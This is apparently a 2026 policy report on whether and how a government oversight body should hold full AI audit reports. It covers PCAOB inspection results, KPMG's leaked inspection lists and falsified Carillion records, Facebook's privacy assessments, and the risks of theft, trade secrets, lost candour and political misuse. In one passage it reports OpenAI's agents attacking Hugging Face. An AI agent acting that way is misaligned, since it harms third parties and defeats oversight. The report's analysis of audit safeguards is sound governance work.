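| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its PCAOB inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, suggests in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the inspectors may have become more lenient.

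Kramer calculates that the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 had about a one in 14,000 chance of arising from random variation. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The PCAOB had published a staff study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement, but it published none for this one. Meanwhile, the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff.

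Kramer also points to the dates on the reports. The PCAOB gave all of the previous year's Big Four reports the same date, but this year it dated the Deloitte and KPMG reports May 21, the PwC report June 12 and the EY report July 22. Kramer thinks the most plausible explanation is that some firms objected to draft findings and that the board or the SEC removed them, but admits this is speculation. The law keeps draft findings and firms' objections confidential, so outsiders can't compare the drafts with the published reports.

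The suspicion is reasonable, but these figures neither confirm it nor rule it out. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that the Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, so 8% is less unusual than the recent trend makes it look. Canada's regulator also recorded a large fall between 2023 and 2025, which suggests at least some of the improvement is real. Regulators elsewhere have seen less progress. In a survey of 52 jurisdictions described in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, the three-year average rate of inspection findings at the six largest networks rose from 30% to 33%.

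#### Why the rate is a poor measure of quality

PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) cautions that these inspection results aren't necessarily comparable between years or firms, because inspectors look at a different mix of audits each time. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, says the findings aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

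The Deloitte report shows how little the rate can reveal about a firm's typical audit. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits in 2025 but chose only 12 of them at random. None of those 12 was deficient, nor were any of the 12 chosen at random the year before. Even with no deficient audits among these 24, the true rate could still be as high as 12% (at 95% confidence).

A single deficiency can also be fairly narrow. In one audit, Deloitte tested too small a sample of revenue from one of the client's business units. A similar mistake in an AI audit would be judging a weapons filter on ten requests.

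An AI oversight body would have even fewer audits to count. Suppose it inspects five a year and finds two deficient in the first year and none in the second. If the auditors hadn't improved and each audit still had a 40% chance of being deficient, there would be about an 8% chance of finding none. The oversight body would learn more by describing each deficiency in detail than by counting them. It could also have a second team of inspectors judge some of the same files independently, to check whether its own standards had slipped.

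Timing would be a bigger problem. The August 2026 reports mostly cover audits of financial years that ended in 2024, so the public learned about a deficient audit around 20 months after the audited year ended. The auditor hears about problems much sooner, during the inspection, but an inspection after a catastrophe could only help explain it.

### KPMG obtained the inspectors' lists

Inspection results can also improve because auditors find out which files inspectors will review. KPMG's American firm had done badly in PCAOB inspections and was under pressure to improve. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Another PCAOB employee later leaked more lists of planned inspections.

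KPMG staff used the lists to re-review the selected audits and revise some of the working papers after the firm had issued its reports. The firm learned of the leak from someone inside KPMG and reported it to regulators in 2017. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC, which had also found that KPMG staff cheated on internal training exams.

The PCAOB could read every working paper and question everyone involved, but the papers would no longer have shown how KPMG normally worked. The pressure of inspections may have improved some of KPMG's audits, but it also gave senior staff a reason to cheat. An oversight body that publishes rankings of AI auditors should expect those auditors to be tempted in the same way.

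Auditors then had 45 days after issuing a report to complete the file, which left time for this kind of revision. The PCAOB has since cut the limit to 14 days. An AI auditor could reduce the opportunity further by sending the oversight body a cryptographic hash of its entire file on the day it signs the report. Any later change to the file would then be detectable, even if the oversight body had never held a copy.

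If inspectors open every AI auditor's file, they can keep secret only which parts they plan to read. Even that could leak, because the most obvious next employer for an AI inspector is an auditor or a developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. The KPMG case is a good reason to apply them to inspectors too.

### KPMG misled inspectors about Carillion

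Carillion, a large British construction and outsourcing company audited by KPMG, collapsed in January 2018. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, had inspected KPMG's file on the 2016 audit, and KPMG staff had given the inspectors false and misleading documents. These included meeting minutes that staff had written during the inspection and passed off as records from the time of the audit.

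KPMG discovered the deception and reported it. In 2022 a tribunal fined the firm £14.4 million for misleading the FRC about its audits of Carillion and Regenersis, and also penalised the individuals involved. The following year, the FRC fined KPMG another £21 million for failures in its audits of Carillion.

The case shows the risk of relying on the auditor's own records. If an inspector asks why a file contains no evidence of a discussion, the auditor could fabricate some. The FRC had the working papers and could question the audit team, but the same people controlled both the papers and the answers.

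Inspectors of AI audits would have an advantage because they could check at least part of the audit file against the developer's records. If an auditor claims to have sent a model 50 requests in March, the developer's servers should have logged them, and the auditor would have trouble faking those logs without the developer's help. However, some evaluations run on the auditor's own equipment, so the developer may have no logs of them. A developer might also help fake records to protect a favourable report.

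Records of interviews and internal discussions would be at least as easy to fake as KPMG's minutes, because an AI model can write plausible notes in seconds. These records matter most when an inspector wants to know why the auditor accepted a refusal of access or dropped a finding. An auditor could timestamp its notes with an outside service every day, so it couldn't invent them a year later. This wouldn't prove the notes were true, but the auditor would have to plan any lie before it knew what the inspectors would ask.

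### Facebook's privacy assessments

The closest parallel to an AI compliance audit may be the privacy assessments of Facebook. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement order required an independent assessor to examine the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, and the FTC received the assessments.

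PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. But a researcher had earlier used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this in December 2015, during the period PwC assessed. The FTC announced an investigation only in March 2018, after newspapers reported the story.

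The FTC eventually accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order in several ways. It alleged, for example, that Facebook had let apps collect data about users' friends when those friends had tried to restrict who could see it. It also accused the company of using phone numbers people had supplied for security to advertise to them. The private assessments had not prompted the FTC to act on either practice.

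Part of the problem was that the original order let an assessor rely heavily on what Facebook's managers said about their own controls. The assessor could then truthfully report that the controls worked as the company described without finding out what was happening to users' data. An official who read the complete assessment would mostly have learned what Facebook believed, or wanted others to believe, about itself.

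In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which made several changes to the assessments:

- The assessor must base its conclusions on its own fact-finding, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on statements from Facebook's management.
- The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.
- Facebook may not mislead the assessor.
- The assessor must keep its documents and give them to the FTC on request.
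- The assessor reports every quarter to an independent privacy committee of Facebook's board.

In 2023 the FTC announced that the assessor working under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme, whereas earlier assessments had been favourable. However, this is only one company, and after a $5 billion penalty any assessor would have known that the FTC was paying attention, so the new rules may explain only part of the change.

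Illinois's compliance audits will share some of the weaknesses of Facebook's early assessments, since the state can't remove a poor auditor or demand its documents. The FTC added both powers after those assessments failed. In AI, the failure that leads officials to rewrite the rules could be much worse than a leak of personal data.

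## What can go wrong when an oversight body holds the full report?

The FTC can now demand the documents of Facebook's privacy assessor. A similar power over AI auditors would give the government more dangerous documents than these, because a full audit report may describe how to get past a developer's safeguards. Developers also worry about their trade secrets, and auditors may learn less if the people they speak to expect an enforcement agency to read what they say. Most of these risks depend heavily on how the oversight body stores and uses the report.

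### Theft

An oversight body with full reports from five developers would hold descriptions of the weaknesses in each developer's safeguards. Someone who stole the reports could compare them and attack the developer with the weakest safeguards.

Hackers have broken into comparable government systems before:

- In January 2024, they got into a system at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that they took any data. It had encrypted the files, and the hackers' access didn't extend to the keys.
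- For more than a year, until early 2025, hackers could read the emails of about 100 officials at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. The emails included sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back on what they sent the regulator electronically.
- In 2016, hackers took unpublished company results from the SEC's filing system, and traders made at least $4.1 million from them.

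CISA's system is the closest match to a store of audit reports, and its encryption seems to have worked. The bank regulator's emails show that a secure store gives little protection if officials discuss its contents by ordinary email.

Attackers are also getting better tools. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems. The exercise was authorised, but a future thief may have a similar model.

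The oversight body's copy of a report adds to the risk of theft, even though developers hold the same information and also get hacked. In early 2023, for example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. Suppose that five developers hold one report each, the oversight body holds copies of all five, and each of these six organizations has a 2% chance of a serious theft each year. Without the central store, thieves would take an average of 0.1 reports a year. The central store would double that average to 0.2 by adding a 2% chance of losing all five reports at once.

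The oversight body can do more to make what it holds less useful to an attacker. To judge the auditor in the invented weapons filter example, an official needs to know that 21 of the 30 unreported requests got through, but doesn't need their exact wording unless somebody is going to repeat the test. The wording could therefore stay with the developer, and most of the remaining details would become less useful to an attacker once the developer had fixed the filter. The main exception is a weakness that nobody knows how to fix, especially if several developers' models share it.

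### Trade secrets

American law makes it much easier for the government to demand trade secrets than to publish them. The starting point is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data to sell its pesticides. Congress had let the EPA publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications, and Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation.

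The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken them depended on what the law said when Monsanto submitted the data:

- Before October 22, 1972, the law made no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until September 30, 1978, the law promised to protect data that Monsanto marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking, for which Monsanto could seek compensation.
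- From October 1, 1978, the law warned companies how the EPA might use and disclose their data. Monsanto accepted those terms in return for permission to sell pesticides, so it again had no claim.

The problem in the middle period was that the EPA might disclose the data or use it to help competitors, not that its officials had read it. Congress can therefore probably require developers to file full reports, as long as officials keep the secrets in them confidential. If officials broke a statutory promise of confidentiality, the government might have to pay for the loss.

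Developers would have a better case against forced publication. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said selling raisins was not a special benefit the government could offer in exchange for property. AI developers generally don't need a licence to sell a model, so a court might see them as more like raisin growers than pesticide makers. In 2002 a federal appeals court also struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

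#### Records requests and lawsuits

Even without the exemptions in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, the federal Freedom of Information Act protects confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm to get this protection. Federal agencies must generally warn a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, so that the company can object or sue.

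Recent experience suggests that requesters will get too little information rather than too much. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House declined to produce key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework after reaching an agreement in September 2026 with the nonprofit that sued for them. But these were the government's own documents, and officials may be less determined to protect a company's.

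Someone suing a developer might also try to get the report from the oversight body. Congress prevented this for the PCAOB by making its inspection materials privileged and exempt from civil discovery. The PCAOB can still share them with the SEC and certain other authorities without losing that protection. A similar rule for AI would not hinder inspectors, and plaintiffs could still ask the developer for its original records.

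#### Staff who leave

Former inspectors are a harder problem because they can take what they learned to a competitor. A federal employee who illegally discloses a trade secret can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. But a court can't make a former inspector forget how an audited company trains its models, and that company may never find out that the inspector's new employer is using its method.

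In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that a credible government evaluator will have to hire people from frontier developers, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. This makes a revolving door almost unavoidable. Long cooling-off periods would protect secrets but discourage applicants, who would already be giving up a much higher salary.

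According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI also fear that private evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. If a law applied the second measure to government inspectors, the oversight body would need a separate team for each developer, and no inspector could notice that one auditor had tested far less than another.

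Still, developers already trust many people with sensitive documents. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers, but all full-time employees can read the unredacted version. A full audit report may be more sensitive, but if thousands of employees can safely read the roadmap, a dozen named officials could probably be trusted with an audit report.

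### Loss of candour

Suppose an engineer knows that their company's weapons filter fails more often than the company admits. The engineer might tell an auditor who wants to help fix it, but say much less if the auditor's notes could end up with the Attorney General. The auditor, in turn, might write only "some room for improvement" to avoid exposing its client to legal action. The oversight body would then receive the full report, but the report would contain less information.

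#### Aviation

In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes names before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sees the reports. The FAA is not allowed to use them for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The FAA first ran the scheme itself, in 1975, but soon handed it to NASA because people were more likely to trust a body that couldn't punish them.

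A 2001 law in Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers. Their reports rose from about 15 in the year before to more than 900 in the year after. However, the law also made it an offence not to report, so the protection can't explain the whole increase.

#### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO inspects plants and keeps its reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withhold INPO reports from an advocacy group, partly because INPO might stop sharing them with the NRC if they were released.

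INPO's experience also suggests that frank, confidential reports probably need a regulator with enforcement powers to be effective. *Hostages of Each Other*, by Joseph Rees, describes how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. After that, the company's board took INPO's criticism far more seriously.

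#### How much of this applies to AI audits?

A pilot who reports a mistake tells the regulator something it might never have discovered, whereas a compulsory audit is supposed to find things out whether or not the company volunteers them. The aviation evidence is therefore a good reason to protect what employees say in interviews, but a much weaker reason to protect test results, which the auditor can obtain without relying on anyone to be candid.

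European platform audits offer mixed evidence on whether auditors hold back when a regulator will read their full reports. In 2025, auditors gave most platforms a negative overall opinion, although they knew the Commission would read the full reports. But several auditors declined to judge matters that the Commission was already investigating.

Even without government involvement, AI evaluators can hold back and developers can be slow to share information. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. According to Reuters, the two groups said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, but that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. The investigation took six days instead of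 the planned two, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

A legislator could let the oversight body use everything in the report to judge the auditor, but bar it from penalising the developer for problems the developer had volunteered and promptly fixed. Deliberate violations and serious incidents would not be protected, just as accidents and crimes are excluded from similar protection in aviation. A bland report would then be riskier for the auditor than a frank one, and the auditor could be frank without exposing its client to a fine.

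This would still leave some cases where an official knew about a violation but couldn't punish it. Developers might also wait to volunteer problems until just before an auditor was certain to find them.

### Political misuse

Almost every honest audit report contains a sentence that would look bad in a headline. An administration that disliked a developer could leak that sentence, or use a minor finding as an excuse to restrict the developer's models, while ignoring worse findings about a friendlier company.

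Events in 2026 make such retaliation easy to imagine. KIRO 7 reported that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, at a time when the company was raising concerns about military uses of its AI. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) cites a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order, when the government had no published criteria for reviewing models. These events don't prove retaliation, since the models' hacking abilities also gave the government a security reason to act.

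The government did all this without a full audit report, so withholding reports won't prevent political pressure. A report might help the developer, because a judge could compare an official's claims with an independent auditor's findings. But the developer would need a right to go to court quickly, since 19 days is a long time in this industry.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests several limits on an agency's power. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on a short list of violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The last limit could weaken inspection. The list includes cases where the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. An official who found that a qualified auditor with good access had left out 30 test results would struggle to fit the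 omission into any of those categories.

### Reports that nobody reads

An oversight body can also do harm by failing to use the full report. The developer can truthfully say that the regulator has it, and the public may assume that somebody has checked it. Gujarat's pollution regulator, for example, received full reports for years and hardly used them.

Secrecy makes this hard to detect. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the government is hiding little about its testing framework because there is little to hide so far, but outsiders can't tell whether that is right.

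The reading is manageable. If five developers each produced two reports a year, and two specialists spent three weeks on each report, the work would take 60 person-weeks a year, or a little more than one full-time job. Inspecting the working papers and repeating tests would take far longer, and Khan thinks the supply of expert staff would limit the work more than computing power would.

The oversight body could publish how many reports its staff had read, how many questions they had sent to auditors, and how many audit files they had opened. Publishing these numbers would not reveal any secrets. Officials could still inflate them by asking trivial questions, although they would have to open the report to do so.

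### Which safeguards still allow re-performance?

Most safeguards slow inspection without preventing it. Replacing the full report with a summary is the exception, because nobody can repeat a test from a description that omits the auditor's method.

| Safeguard | Main risk it reduces | Cost to inspection | Can inspectors still repeat tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on the developer's premises | Theft from the oversight body | The developer may learn what interests the inspectors, and they can't easily compare developers | Yes, if the visit includes the test logs and a snapshot of the model |
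| Confidential annex for details an attacker could use | Theft | An extra step before inspectors see the exact requests | Yes, if they can open the annex |
| Named, cleared readers | Leaks | Delays, and fewer outside experts | Yes, once any second auditor has clearance |
| Access logs | Leaks and political misuse | Very little, provided the auditor and developer can't see them | Yes |
| Limits on use in enforcement | Loss of candour | Officials may know about violations they can't penalise | Yes |
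| Secure room at the oversight body | Theft and leaks | Slow work, with few people in the room | Partly. They can rescore stored transcripts, but need access to the developer's systems to test the model |
| Summary instead of the full report | Theft and leaks | Inspectors see only what the summary's author chose | No |

Access logs are the cheapest of these safeguards, but they deter only people who expect someone to check them. Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration, used confidential information about drug approvals to make more than $3 million trading stocks between 2006 and 2011. AI inspectors could face the same temptation if developers go public.

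The value of reading the report on the developer's premises depends on what else the official can examine there. A visit to read only the report adds little except inconvenience. But if the developer also keeps the auditor's sealed file and a snapshot of the model there, the official can compare the report with the logs and rerun tests. The developer shouldn't be able to watch, because it could then prepare for the next visit.

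Brundage and colleagues mention two arrangements from company mergers that could help. A "clean room" is an isolated place for analysing sensitive information, and a "clean team" is a group that sees the information but takes no part in decisions where having seen it would create a conflict of interest. An oversight body could, for example, keep staff who read developers' secrets out of government decisions about which AI products to buy. Brundage and colleagues also warn that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing some material, which would further shrink the pool of cleared readers.

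One proposal is to have an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share. This would be more useful for narrow questions, such as how many requests a log contains, than for a general summary. The inspector would still need a reason to trust the AI system, particularly if the developer being examined had built it.

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, may eventually offer a better solution. They could let an inspector run tests on a model without the inspector seeing the model or its owner seeing the tests. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

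For now, the most practical arrangement is probably to split the material. The oversight body would hold the full report except for its most exploitable details, and a few named officials would read it in a secure room. The developer would keep the annex, test logs and model snapshot, and would have to preserve them and open them to inspectors on request. Someone who stole the oversight body's reports would still learn each developer's weaknesses, but not exactly how to exploit them.

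### What developers say the government should receive

The largest American developers have become more open to outside audits since 2025. In March 2025, Google urged the White House to oppose disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets or help adversaries get around safeguards. Anthropic's transparency proposal that July relied on published documents and didn't include mandatory outside audits. By June 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all proposed some form of required outside examination, but they differed on what the government should see.

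An oversight body might receive a complete report that contains very little. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes that auditors submit every final report confidentially to a new regulatory organisation, which the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. But auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, "such as model cards", which developers often publish anyway. Companies could also address the findings and propose corrections before the auditor finalised the report. Any finding dropped from the draft would appear only in the auditor's file.

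Anthropic's framework would let private evaluators read the unredacted risk report and question the company, but it does not clearly give the government as much access. A government agency would receive an annual certificate of compliance, incident reports, detailed security documents on request, and the categories of weakness found in tests of the company's defences. The framework limits redactions to public-facing documents, which might imply that the agency gets everything else in full, but this is not explicit. Anthropic also hopes that a government agency could eventually do the evaluators' job, in which case officials would presumably see the unredacted risk report.

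OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes two kinds of private examination. Findings from periodic technical assessments would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The paper names no recipient for findings from annual compliance audits. It also leaves developers to publish safety reports with "appropriate redactions". Khan objects that the grounds for redaction could cover almost anything, and wants developers to file a confidential unredacted version with a regulator and somebody to settle disputes over the redactions.

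OpenAI would prefer the federal government to handle the most sensitive material. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, says that federal rules could set consistent standards for assessors' security and their access to highly sensitive information. Lehane still endorsed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, although AB 1405 could let state officials obtain an auditor's files in an investigation.

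None of the three companies' papers proposes giving the government an auditor's working papers. OpenAI has since backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. For the largest developers, those audits come with a duty to hand over supporting materials on request, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it supports that duty.

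## Who should hold the right of access?

Google and OpenAI would send audit findings to different bodies, and legislators could also choose a new federal office, a state agency or an attorney general. Whoever gets the reports needs enough technical skill to understand them, the power to act on them, the ability to keep them secure, and independence from both industry and politicians. No candidate currently does well on all four.

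### A non-profit that audits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It would set baseline standards for AI auditors, check whether auditors meet them, and accredit auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could also fine an auditor for a serious violation or refer the case to an enforcement agency. Its standards would need final approval from a government.

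A non-profit's main advantage is that it can hire more skilled staff, because it can pay more than a government agency. Its power would be mostly over auditors. That is enough when an inspector finds that an auditor left out 30 test results, but if the same file shows that a developer's safeguards are dangerously weak, the non-profit would have to pass the case to an agency that can act against the developer.

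To stop one government or industry from controlling the non-profit, Brundage and colleagues suggest several guards:

- several governments would endorse its standards and could appoint and remove board members
- its money would come from diverse sources
- it would have transparent rules on conflicts of interest
- people from outside the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation on the board

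Shared appointments would be hard to arrange in the United States. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court treated PCAOB members as officers of the United States and struck down limits on the SEC's power to remove them. So an American board that could fine auditors probably couldn't include members whom only a foreign government could dismiss. A body whose only role was to accredit auditors might have more freedom over appointments, but it would have less power.

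Diverse funding is also difficult because there are so few developers. The PCAOB's 2026 fee spreads $306 million across public companies and brokers, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). If five AI developers shared a similar fee, each would be a major funder. A compulsory fee would at least stop a developer from withholding its share after an inspection it disliked.

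Brundage and colleagues accept that passing the necessary laws may take time. Meanwhile, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for regular public analysis of audits and auditors. The analysts could check whether a report explains its methods well enough for somebody to repeat the work. But unless they get the unredacted reports, they may blame an auditor for vagueness that the developer's redactions caused.

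### What happened to the PCAOB

The PCAOB (2025) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation that Congress established. However, the SEC appoints its board members and must approve its standards and budget (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*). The PCAOB is therefore formally outside the government but controlled by a government agency.

In 2025 some members of Congress tried to abolish it. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the SEC's budget request included about $100 million in case the SEC had to take over the PCAOB's work. The attempt failed, according to AllMind's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, but the PCAOB has changed a lot since then:

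- For 2026, the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. The chair's pay fell by 52% and other members' pay by 42%.
- In January 2026, the SEC named Logothetis as chairman, along with three new members. Logothetis had spent 40 years at EY, and one of the new members was working in the White House's budget office (Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026)).
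- In March, the SEC began hiring managers for its own group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggested that the lead role in punishing auditors may be moving to the SEC.
- In June, the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.
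- In August, it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.
- In November, it approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is about 12% below the 2025 budget.

Some of this is defensible. Atkins argues that the SEC must check the PCAOB's considerable power over audit firms, and that the PCAOB's fee works like a tax on public companies. A chairman with 40 years in auditing also presumably knows how auditors cut corners. The budget cuts are fairly modest compared with those at the SEC, which lost 15% of its staff and up to 40% in some divisions, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. The PCAOB can also still discipline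 auditors. On September 30, a federal court ruled in its favour in a case arising from proceedings against two anonymous auditors, according to Plotnick's *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (2026).

The SEC changed the PCAOB's leadership, pay and budget in a few months without a new law. Brundage and colleagues focus on government approval of standards, but control over appointments and money probably matters more. Legislators could protect an AI auditing board somewhat by staggering its members' terms and setting its fee by a formula. The formula would also make it harder for officials to reduce inspections quietly.

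Two of the PCAOB's practices would also work badly for AI auditing. Its new strategy, according to Umesh, focuses enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, but a lenient AI audit may cause none for years. The PCAOB must also keep investigations confidential until it settles or decides them. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that accounting firms therefore try to "slow roll" cases so that disclosure comes several years later. AI models change too quickly for such delays.

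The PCAOB is an unlikely candidate to oversee AI auditors. In November it created a "Super Intelligence Unit" in its enforcement division (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*), but its legal remit is still the audits of public companies and brokers.

### A federal office that licenses auditors

The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have far more power than a non-profit, since the official would read IVOs' full reports, demand the supporting materials and revoke the IVOs' licences. However, the bill provides very few resources for this work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office exists only through a line in the bill's definitions. The bill gives the office no budget or special hiring authority and very little power to charge fees, but requires it to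 write several sets of regulations within 180 days.

An earlier draft gave most of these duties to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts above the normal government scale. Congress could restore the money before passing the bill or appropriate it later. Without the money, the Under Secretary might receive a detailed report on weapons safeguards and have nobody to judge whether the tests were any good.

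The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The Senate would therefore have no vote on an official who would hold the industry's most sensitive audit reports. The LessWrong critique suggests that this appointment process is left over from the earlier draft, in which the Secretary appointed CAISI's director.

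The bill limits what this official could do to developers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* supports leaving assessment to private specialists, while the Commerce Department sets licensing criteria and intervenes only over an imminent catastrophic risk. But political pressure could still reach developers through the IVOs. For example, an Under Secretary could protect a favoured developer by threatening the licence of an IVO that criticised it. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary doesn't mention any review of their independence from the administration.

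#### Could CAISI do the reading?

CAISI has the most relevant experience in the federal government, although the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But Paul Christiano, one of the experts the article names, has since left, according to the LessWrong critique.

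CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A separate bill from Obernolte, who also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, would make CAISI permanent and provide $20 million a year. He thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, also supports more funding and says that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

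If each specialist costs $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, CAISI could afford 25 specialists on $10 million, 50 on $20 million and 250 on $100 million. Reading ten full reports a year would occupy only slightly more than one specialist. CAISI's small budget is therefore a poor reason to withhold the reports, although CAISI probably couldn't also inspect the auditors' files and repeat tests on that budget while continuing its other work.

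CAISI's independence is a bigger problem. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The next director resigned after three months. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reported that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

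Some people think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and prominence. It may need both, because it has little influence. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government blocked it in June, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. A similar office could read and fully understand an audit report, but still find that nobody with authority was interested in its findings.

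### Government examiners first, private auditors later

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants government staff to examine developers themselves until private auditors are ready. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. In each area of risk, such as cyberattacks, the government and one accredited IVO both examine the developer. The developer chooses the IVO.
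3. Two IVOs examine the developer in each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

An area would move to the next phase only after the regulator certifies that enough accredited IVOs exist to cover it, which may never happen. Even in the third phase, the government would still do a share of the examinations in every area, and its staff would inspect the IVOs' work. In every phase, IVOs would check only compliance, and the government would judge adequacy itself because that judgement shapes the next set of safety standards.

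This approach would make government staff much better at reading private audit reports. An official who has spent a month testing weapons filters is more likely to notice that an auditor's two days of testing were inadequate. The second examination also checks the auditor's findings without relying on the auditor's files. If an IVO found that 18% of harmful requests got through and the government found 70%, somebody would have to explain the difference. Under ARI's proposal, any marked difference would trigger a review, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

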